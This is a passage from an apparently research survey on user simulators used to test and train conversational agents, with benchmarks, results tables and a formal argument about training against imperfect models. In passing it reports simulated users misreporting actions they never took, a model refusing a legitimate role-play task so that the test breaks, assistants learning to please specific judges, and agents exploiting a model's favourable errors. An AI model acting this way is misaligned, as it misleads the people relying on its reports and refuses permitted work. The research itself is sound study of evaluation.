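A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it gave Mei's name, postcode, both requests and her order of preference in its first message, the agent might still reach the right database, but with far less work than it would need to do with a real customer. A simulator that wrote in fragments, as a tired customer might, could still make up an order number.

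To measure outcome calibration, researchers sort tasks into groups by difficulty and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) · |success with simulated users − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy tasks with simulated users and 80 per cent with people. On the hard tasks, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time with simulated users and 30 per cent with people. Its overall success rate is 55 per cent with both, but the calibration error is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

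### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. After each conversation, the customer filled in a survey about the agent.

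The researchers combined six components into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, or how much the user reveals and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan
- outcome calibration, as 100 · (1 − calibration error)
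- agreement with people's survey ratings, as 100 · (1 − average gap)

The index is the plain average of the six. Each of the first four is itself an average over several behaviours, which the researchers compared using the Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's rate for a behaviour and H is the human rate,

Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 60 per cent of a simulator's messages contain a polite expression and 30 per cent of people's do, the score is 100 · 2 · 30 / 90, or 67. Rates of 2 and 1 per cent also give 67, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A small difference in a rare behaviour can therefore lower the score as much as a large difference in a common one.

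The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst, a model fine-tuned to imitate people, scored 46.9. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with one another.

Many simulators were too polite and wordy. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of messages from people. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49 per cent of its messages, while people used them in 15 per cent.

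Simulators also tended to give too much information at once. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns.

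Some simulators expressed doubt more often than real users did, and others less often. GPT-4o did so in 14.6 per cent of its messages, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8b, a fine-tuned simulator, did so in only 3.0 per cent.

When something went wrong, simulators objected less than people did. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a booking for the wrong trip. The human participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to adding bags to another booking. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. These rates are based on counts of certain words anywhere in a conversation, so they do not measure how often a message was a response to an error.

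The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of conversations. It succeeded less often with all four models fine-tuned to act like users or people than it did with real people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

Simulators' survey ratings were inflated too. GPT-5.1's rating of how human-like the agent was exceeded people's by 55 per cent of the scale's range, and its overall rating was higher by 18 per cent of the range. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

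The participants also disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that scored 1. A simulator with good outcome calibration therefore predicts how often the agent will pass the check, which is not the same as how often customers will be satisfied.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not fix these problems. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

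The human participants were playing a role as well. Someone who really needed the $54 back might have argued harder than a paid volunteer.

### What a single score can hide

The table shows how differently simulators can reach similar scores. The row for people compares groups of participants with one another.

| Simulator | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
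|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same calibration error as people, yet it ranks below GPT-3.5-turbo, whose error was four times as large. Calibration is only a sixth of the index, so that difference changes the score by only 4.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a better choice for estimating how often an agent will pass the check, and GPT-5.1 for seeing how the agent copes with annoyed customers. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the index's components separately.

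Measures of a single quality can conflict. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some simulators scored as realistic by a language-model judge differed from people in the variety of their vocabulary. Scores also changed when the researchers used a different judge.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures detect obvious failures. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and replayed them with simulated users. They then spoiled the simulators in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or making the simulator stop early or approve broken work. A useful measure should give a spoiled replay a lower score than a normal one.

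The four sets of measures adapted from earlier studies each detected at most six of the ten failures, and the set from the User-Sim Index study detected none. All four missed a simulator that favoured one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' ranking. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The User-Sim Index was designed for customer service, so it may work better there. The team's own measures detected all ten failures, but the team had also chosen the failures.

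### Differences between groups of users

A simulator that matches the average user may still match particular groups poorly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person did four tasks.

The researchers first tested the same agent with different simulators on all 115 shop tasks. It succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good versions of an agent could therefore appear to differ by nearly 9 percentage points if they were tested with different simulators.

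On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time with simulated users and 45.2 per cent with Americans. These averages are close because gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

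Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact, because the researchers sorted tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs and then compared those same results with results from real people. If the agent normally succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, it has a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, which would place the task among the hardest. But this can't explain differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

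| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The Standard American English speakers were white and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

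A developer who tested only with simulated users would overestimate how well the agent serves the second group, and might look for the wrong problems. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. Human users more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it than simulated users did.

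Changing the simulator's instructions reduced its calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and city from the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

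### Failures that the agent's score does not reveal

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) graded simulated users on whether they followed their scenarios, separately from whether the agent succeeded. It tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, covering telecoms, banking, an airline and a shop. The agent was always GPT-5.5.

For each task, a language model turned the simulator's private instructions into a list of pass-or-fail criteria, between five and six on average. A second model reviewed the lists, and the first then graded the conversations. A simulator passed a conversation only if it met every criterion that applied.

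The agent's average success rate varied from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent depending on the user simulator. The simulated user failed at least once in 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

The most common failure was giving information too early. All the simulators had instructions to wait for the agent to ask, but one began a telecoms conversation by giving its name and phone number. On average, the agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower when this happened. Simulators departed from the user's goal less often, but the success rate was 51.5 points lower when they did. A developer watching only the agent's score would therefore miss the early disclosures and notice only the departures from the goal.

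Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. Among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions when the user revealed too much. An agent that is bad at finding out what it needs to know could pass such a test. In the telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the user, but Sonnet followed the scenario in only 47.4 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7 per cent.

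Some simulators invented events. Simulated telecoms users have their own tools for changing a simulated phone's settings. In one successful conversation, the user claimed to be turning off Airplane Mode but never used the tool, so it stayed on.

The grading model missed some failures of this kind. In 54 telecoms conversations, records of the phone tools showed that the user had not carried out a required action, but the grading model marked every criterion as passed in 23 of them. Jain and Sandhu's manual check was small.

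A simulator that follows its scenario perfectly may be less realistic, because people forget or misunderstand parts of their instructions, as the participants in *Lost in Simulation* did. A simulator that made the same mistakes would resemble people more closely but score worse on following the scenario. Following the scenario matters more for testing one specific skill under controlled conditions, while realism matters more for predicting how an agent will do with the public.

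### Ranking assistants

Simulators seem more useful for comparing assistants than for predicting exact success rates. If a simulator overstates every assistant's success rate by 10 points, the ranking stays the same.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users and had a language model rate the assistants in the simulated conversations.

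They compared the two sets of ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each assistant, they averaged the ratings within each of three difficulty levels or document types, which gave 27 averages per task. When the simulator had only basic information about the user, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user's habits and preferences raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulated conversations cost less than 3 per cent as much as human ones.

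The correlations were much lower for individual conversations, at 0.36 for maths and 0.33 for documents. People's ratings vary too much for any simulator to predict each one exactly. Among pairs of people who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, 78.5 per cent gave different ratings. Averaging removes much of this variation.

The method also did poorly at separating assistants of similar quality. When the researchers ranked just the nine assistants on documents, the correlation was only 0.37. People had given seven of the nine average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven could easily have been due to chance.

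The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulators were meant to reproduce, so the results show that a simulator can stand in for users whose conversations a developer already has. They are weaker evidence about new users.

Simulators with more human-like messages did not always give ratings closer to people's. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found something similar when they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The SimulatorArena simulator came closest to the reference ranking of agents, while the team's own simulator most resembled the users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

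### Why a better assistant can be a worse user

In the User-Sim Index study, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Outside the GPT models, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trace the gap between simulated and real users to post-training, which rewards assistants for complete, clear and well-organised answers. A model trained this way tends to write the same way when it plays a user, whereas real users often type as little as they can and add details later. This is consistent with the finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices.

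Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, and fine-tuned a language model to predict the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when users stop replying. This model, UserLM-8b, is the fine-tuned simulator that Zhou's team later tested.

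On conversations from a different dataset, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. A perplexity of 7.4 means that predicting each word fragment was, on average, about as hard as picking from seven or eight equally likely options. Training worked better from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

When GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and maths, it scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic users. But a user that was confusing without being realistic would also lower the score, and in τ-bench, UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its User-Sim Index was only 62.0.

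To play Mei Davis, a model must follow a detailed instruction while writing like someone who isn't following one. Post-training helps models follow instructions but seems to make them write less like real users. UserLM-8b learned from short summaries of what users wanted, so it may be poorly prepared for complicated scenarios.

Imitating people's writing also leaves out how they work out what they want. In *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) note that users often start with vague goals, forget earlier parts of a conversation and discover preferences only when they see the options. A simulator that is given its full instructions at the start does none of this. They suggest giving it a vague description first and revealing exact preferences only when the assistant makes a concrete proposal. Mei might then discover that she cares about armrests only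 when the agent describes the cheapest office chair.

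## Whether assistants trained with simulated users do better with people

A simulated user can write convincingly and still teach an assistant little, for example because it accepts whatever the assistant offers. Developers therefore have to test a simulator by training an assistant with it and measuring how well that assistant does with people. Comparing the results with those of the same assistant before this training shows whether the training helped. To show that the simulator made the difference, developers also need to compare the assistant with one trained in the same way with another simulator.

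### Early results with role-played users

Ordinary reward models score one reply at a time, which gives an assistant little reason to ask what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulated users to reward replies for where they lead. After each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and the conversation continued for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average, over several such continuations, of

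task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Tokens are the word fragments the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for them, and the rating reflects how engaging the conversation was. Suppose a user asks for a retirement speech. If the assistant drafts one immediately, the conversation might earn 0.5 for success, lose 0.4 for length and get a rating of 0.4, a total of 0.5. If it first asks who is retiring, the figures might be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, a total of 1.2, so the question gets the higher reward even though it contains no speech.

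The researchers trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters this way. Then 201 online workers wrote documents with either this assistant or a conventionally trained one. Those who used the new assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time. Training with role-played users can therefore produce improvements that people notice. But the study did not vary the type of simulated user, so it can't show whether a more realistic one would have helped more. In simulated tests, scoring each reply by looking ahead in the conversation worked better than scoring it immediately, so part of the improvement came from the reward.

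Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight training environments for *UserRL*, including travel booking, persuasion, guessing what the user is thinking of, and the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. A language model writes the user's replies, while fixed rules determine whether the agent has made progress. Agents trained with GPT-4o as the user learned faster and performed better than those trained with the weaker Qwen3-32B, but the latter still performed well when GPT-4o played the user.

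The researchers also report that their agents could do better with real users than with simulated ones, because people offered helpful guidance. This is weak evidence because, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the test had only five participants and a simplified procedure vulnerable to data leakage, in which information that should be hidden affects the result. That paper evaluates its own assistants with users on output quality and user effort. Measuring effort matters because an assistant could improve its results by asking more questions than people want to answer.

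### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the simulator's effect. Every assistant in their main comparison started as the same model with 3 billion parameters, and every simulator was based on the same model with 14 billion. They compared four simulators:

- **Basic role-play.** The model's instructions tell it to act as a human user with a given goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
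- **Role-play with real openings.** The first message comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's chat models. The role-playing model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** This version also starts with a real message, and some conversations add a trait such as impatience or careless typing.
- **Fine-tuned.** The researchers trained the model further on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts with a real message, and it has learned when users stop replying.

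During training, the assistant and the simulator exchanged up to five messages each. Two other language models then scored the conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their average was the reward. The training algorithm compared five conversations that began from the same point. If they scored 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, it made the assistant's replies in the conversation that scored 8 more likely and those in the one that scored 6 less likely. All five used the same persona, since otherwise the assistant could have been rewarded for getting an easier user. A full training run took roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

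In the test with people, 283 participants each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
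|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player produced no measurable benefit, while training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, but some found its answers too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They often found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

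Each turn continued from whichever reply the participant had preferred, so neither assistant ran a whole conversation on its own. The study therefore measures which replies people like within a shared conversation. It could miss the benefit of one assistant's early question if the participant chose the other assistant's reply at that turn.

The role-play result seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, especially since Suh's team took the role-play instruction and the study protocol from it. But the two projects used different assistants and different models to play the user, and CollabLLM's reward included efficiency and engagement, while Suh's judges scored only helpfulness. The newer result shows that training with role-played users can fail to help people, but not that it always will.

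### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning

The only role-player in the human study was the basic one, which invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. People may therefore have preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator partly because of the real openings. The researchers' automated tests help separate the effect of the openings from the effect of fine-tuning the simulator.

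WildBench consists of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant reads each conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models not used in training then check the reply against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. The table also shows scores from conversations with a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later WildChat conversations and which none of the assistants had trained with.

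| Training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins against untrained | Score with the unfamiliar user (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.8 |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | 80.9 |

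On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points and personas for 1.1, which leaves 3.8 for fine-tuning. If WildBench is a good guide to people's choices, the advantage in the human study might have been about half as large against the assistant trained with the best role-player.

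The last row shows an assistant trained without a simulator, to test whether simulation was necessary. It read real WildChat conversations up to some point, wrote a single reply and received a score for it. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and clearly better than those trained with role-players.

WildBench favors this method because the test has the same format as its training. It also can't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation over several turns. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher, depending on which simulator played the user. But the human study did not compare these two assistants, so it does not show that training with a simulator is better than training directly on the conversations used to build the simulator.

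### Where training made no difference

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play on WildBench was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing games (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no reliable difference in maths or coding. Training with the fine-tuned simulator made replies clearer, more specific and more culturally sensitive than the untrained assistant's, but did not reliably improve the accuracy of numbers or code, or how well replies kept to a requested length and format.

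Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which a conversation partner does little to teach. This is plausible for their tests, but it might not hold for a coding agent that works with someone for hours, because misunderstanding the request can then matter as much as a programming error.

The assistants were also very small. The researchers repeated the WildBench comparison with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and got the same order, but both models are far weaker than the assistants most people use. A stronger assistant may already have the skills these ones learned from the fine-tuned simulator. But it might also learn more from a realistic user, because it makes fewer basic mistakes. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

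### Larger simulators

Assistants trained with larger fine-tuned simulators did better, but only the largest simulator gave a clear improvement. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent of the WildBench requirements. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator won 56.8 per cent of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator. Larger simulators also predicted held-out messages from real users better.

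For role-play with personas, the researchers replaced the original model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with these models met 57.5 and 59.2 per cent of the requirements, respectively, compared with 57.7 per cent for the assistant trained with the original. The researchers conclude that using a larger model for role-play brings no benefit. This is slightly too strong, because the assistant trained with the 32-billion model won 53.3 per cent of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion model, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Still, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned 14-billion simulator won 57.4 per cent of comparisons with the one trained with the 32-billion role-player.

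A likely reason for the difference is that a larger model can match human examples more closely when it is fine-tuned on them. Without that fine-tuning, a better model may write more fluently, and real users often don't write fluently.

### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

An assistant might learn habits that work with only one simulator, so Suh's team tested each assistant with all four simulators and with the second fine-tuned one. When the basic role-player played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the same two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, a gap that testing only with the basic role-player would have missed.

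The gap grew as conversations got longer. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, scores fell in later turns both for assistants trained with it and for those trained with the role-player with real openings, but they fell faster for those trained with the role-player. When that role-player was the user, scores stayed almost flat, because its follow-ups were so polite and orderly that a fifth message was hardly more difficult to answer than a second.

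The researchers propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper substitute for testing with people. This test identified the assistant that people preferred, but its scores were a misleading measure of how much the weaker assistant had improved. Training with the basic role-player raised the score with the unfamiliar user from 61.1 to 73.0, yet people did not prefer the result to the untrained assistant. The human study covered only writing tasks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The judges in the simulated test also provided the scores that guided training, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those particular judges rate highly.

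Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were closer to people's in meaning and length, and when they ended conversations when people did (the role-players almost never ended one). Resemblance in word length or capitalisation showed no relationship with how good the assistants were. Few simulators were compared, so these results only suggest what to measure.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also compares simulators by how well the assistants they train do on WildBench. Its simulators rate each reply from the user's point of view, and those ratings are the reward. Assistants trained this way met more requirements than those trained with scores from a separate judge, and the training needed much less computation.

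### MIMESIS and difficult users

Fine-tuning on messages alone teaches a model what users type but not why. Someone who writes "ok, thanks" may be satisfied or have given up. Phan and colleagues built their simulator, also called MIMESIS, in three stages to capture the reasons behind users' messages.

They first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict users' messages, using 21.2 million examples. They then added 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learned to write similar private reasons and reactions before each message, but the agent sees only the message.

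Using the reported thoughts also restored the reasoning and accuracy that the 9-billion-parameter model lost in the first stage. Training on messages alone had largely stopped it from reasoning before it answered. On one test, the median length of its reasoning fell from 540 words to 56, and its accuracy fell from 60.7 to 25.7 per cent. The finished simulator wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning and reached 63.0 per cent.

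In the third stage, the simulator practised 13 kinds of difficult behaviour that a language model had identified in the same conversations. The most common was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late, not answering the assistant's questions, and leaving out information and then blaming the assistant for not knowing it. The simulator played customers in support conversations, and a third of these called for no special behaviour. In the others, its reward was

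(2 · behaviour shown + 1.5 · good timing + 1 · naturalness + 0.5 · consistency with the scenario) / 5

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers halved the total if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by saying it would now act like a frustrated customer. Consistency has little weight in the total, so a simulator that ignored the facts of its scenario would still earn 0.9 if it got full marks for everything else.

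This practice raised the simulator's score for resembling people in τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2 on a version of the User-Sim Index, but it can make the simulator exaggerate. In one task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both without objecting, while the larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing and then asked for a transfer.

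### Real users were harder to help

Phan's team report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real users. It completed 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when three leading general-purpose models played the user. An agent trained with these simulated users would get many of its rewards in conversations that are easier than real ones. With two small Qwen models as the user, the success rate was 15 to 16 points lower than with real users. With every specialised simulator, it was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

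The size of this gap is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues also reported 63.6 per cent for real users in their March study, but with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The human reference scores in the two papers match too. If Phan's team reused those conversations, their human figure comes from an older agent than their simulated figures, and part of the gap exists because the newer agent is more capable. Simulators that make tasks too hard would then look better calibrated than they are. The direction of the gap is more certain, because Zhou's team used the same agent with people and simulators and found that most general-purpose models made the tasks easier.

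### Training agents with MIMESIS

The researchers next froze MIMESIS and used it to train an agent with 8 billion parameters in five of the UserRL environments. They trained a second copy of the agent the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They tested both agents in all eight environments with nine other simulated users, five of them general-purpose models and four specialised simulators.

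The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged between 1.5 and 4.6 points higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 with each of the nine. Across all nine, it scored 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5 and about 18.5 for the untrained model. Because the agent and the training method were the same, the difference comes from the simulated user.

However, almost two thirds of the improvement came from two environments that together hold only 12 per cent of the test tasks. In one, the agent asks questions to clarify a vague request, a skill that a less forthcoming user might well teach. In the other, it has to discover a hidden numerical rule, and it is less obvious why a more human-like user would help. The average gain was about half a point in travel booking, which makes up almost half of the test tasks, and 1.4 points in the τ-bench tasks.

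Another method used the simulator's private thoughts as feedback. After each exchange, a separate language model used the thought and the user's next message to write a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent, given this note, recalculated the probability of each word in the original reply. Training gave more weight to the words to which the copy assigned a higher probability than the agent had. The average score rose to 31.1, with gains for all nine users. The agent does not need these notes once it is in use.

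A simulated user can invalidate a test by refusing its role. Claude Opus 5, one of the nine simulated users, declined to play someone whose mind could be changed in the persuasion tasks. The environment inserted a stock reply and recorded no change of opinion, so every agent scored zero regardless of what it had argued.

Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people, and they acknowledge that transfer to people remains unknown. Testing with nine simulators gives better evidence than testing with one, but all nine are language models and may share the same unrealistic habits. In the experiment by Suh's team, role-play training also raised scores with simulators the assistant had not trained with, but people did not prefer the resulting assistant. MIMESIS may well train agents that work better with people than agents trained with GPT-5.5 do, but the evidence so far comes only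 from tests with other simulators.

### Specialised simulators against general models

The March study ranked several specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b, below many general-purpose models on the User-Sim Index. In October, Phan's team reached a more favourable conclusion with newer simulators. Their version of the index leaves out the survey ratings, so its totals are not directly comparable with those from March.

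| Simulated user | Type | Index without ratings | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osim-8B | Specialised | 80.4 | 0.135 |
| MIMESIS-9B | Specialised | 80.2 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 76.7 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General | 73.1 | 0.192 |
| Ditto-8B | Specialised | 70.8 | 0.166 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 69.3 | 0.208 |
| Sotopia-7B | Specialised | 61.3 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | 57.8 | 0.174 |

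Specialised simulators rank both first and near the bottom, so the label is a poor guide to quality. How a simulator is trained matters more. MIMESIS-9B was trained from Qwen3.5-9B, which ranks last, and scores more than 22 points higher. Its strengths are calibration and its reactions to the agent's errors. In communication style it scored 51.8, slightly below GPT-5.5 and far below the 87.4 for people.

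A simulator's usefulness also depends on the kind of conversation. Suh's team trained their fine-tuned simulator in almost the same way as UserLM-8b. It worked best for training a writing assistant, but the researchers expect it to struggle with the long instructions in τ-bench. A simulator that scores low in customer service may therefore still be useful for training assistants in open conversation.

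The dispute remains open for customer service. Phan's team compared agents trained with a specialised simulator to agents trained with a general model, but tested them only with simulated customers. Suh's team tested their assistants with people, but only on writing tasks. Settling the dispute would take an experiment in which real customers deal with agents that differ only in the simulated customer they trained with.

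## Why an accurate model can fail once an agent is trained against it

In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with a role-playing simulator raised an assistant's scores with simulated users, yet people did not prefer it to the untrained assistant. An unrealistic simulator is one explanation for such a gap. But a gap can also appear when a model predicts people's recorded behaviour almost perfectly. The argument has four premises:

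1. Developers check a model's accuracy on recorded situations, which arose when people dealt with one another or with earlier agents.
2. Training moves the agent towards whatever scores well with the model, which can lead it into situations that the records do not cover.
3. The model has little to go on in those situations, so some of its predictions are too favourable to the agent and others are too unfavourable.
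4. Training steers the agent towards the favourable mistakes, because they raise its score, and away from the unfavourable ones.

The agent may therefore come to depend on the model's mistakes, and accuracy on the records does not guarantee a good result with people.

Suppose the robot in the corridor can also speed past on the wall side. In every recorded encounter it moved at walking pace, and the model correctly gives a probability of 0.7 that the person then takes the window side. The model has no records of a fast robot and happens to give 0.95 for that case, but real people often freeze and take the window side only 60 per cent of the time. Speeding therefore earns the robot an average of 0.9 points with the model but 0.2 with people. The robot learns to speed, although stopping would earn it 0.6 with either. The model's error on the records is still the lowest possible. If the model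 had instead given 0.3 for a fast robot, the robot would not have learned to speed, and the error would have done no harm.

### How large the gap can get

To bound the gap, we need to measure how far the model is from the person. We can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each action and the person's true probability of choosing it. If the model gives the window side a probability of 0.68 and the true figure is 0.70, the distance is 0.02. Developers could easily miss an error this small, since it raises the average negative log-likelihood by only 0.001.

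Suppose the model and the person differ by at most ε in every state the trained agent reaches, and the agent earns between 0 and 1 point at each of T steps. Suppose also that the agent runs twice from the same starting state, once with the person and once with the model.

1. Chance plays a part in what the person and the model do at each step. Because their probabilities differ by at most ε, we can link the two random draws so that both choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε.
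2. As long as the person and the model have chosen the same actions, both runs are in the same state.
3. The probability that the runs have separated by the end of step t is therefore at most tε.
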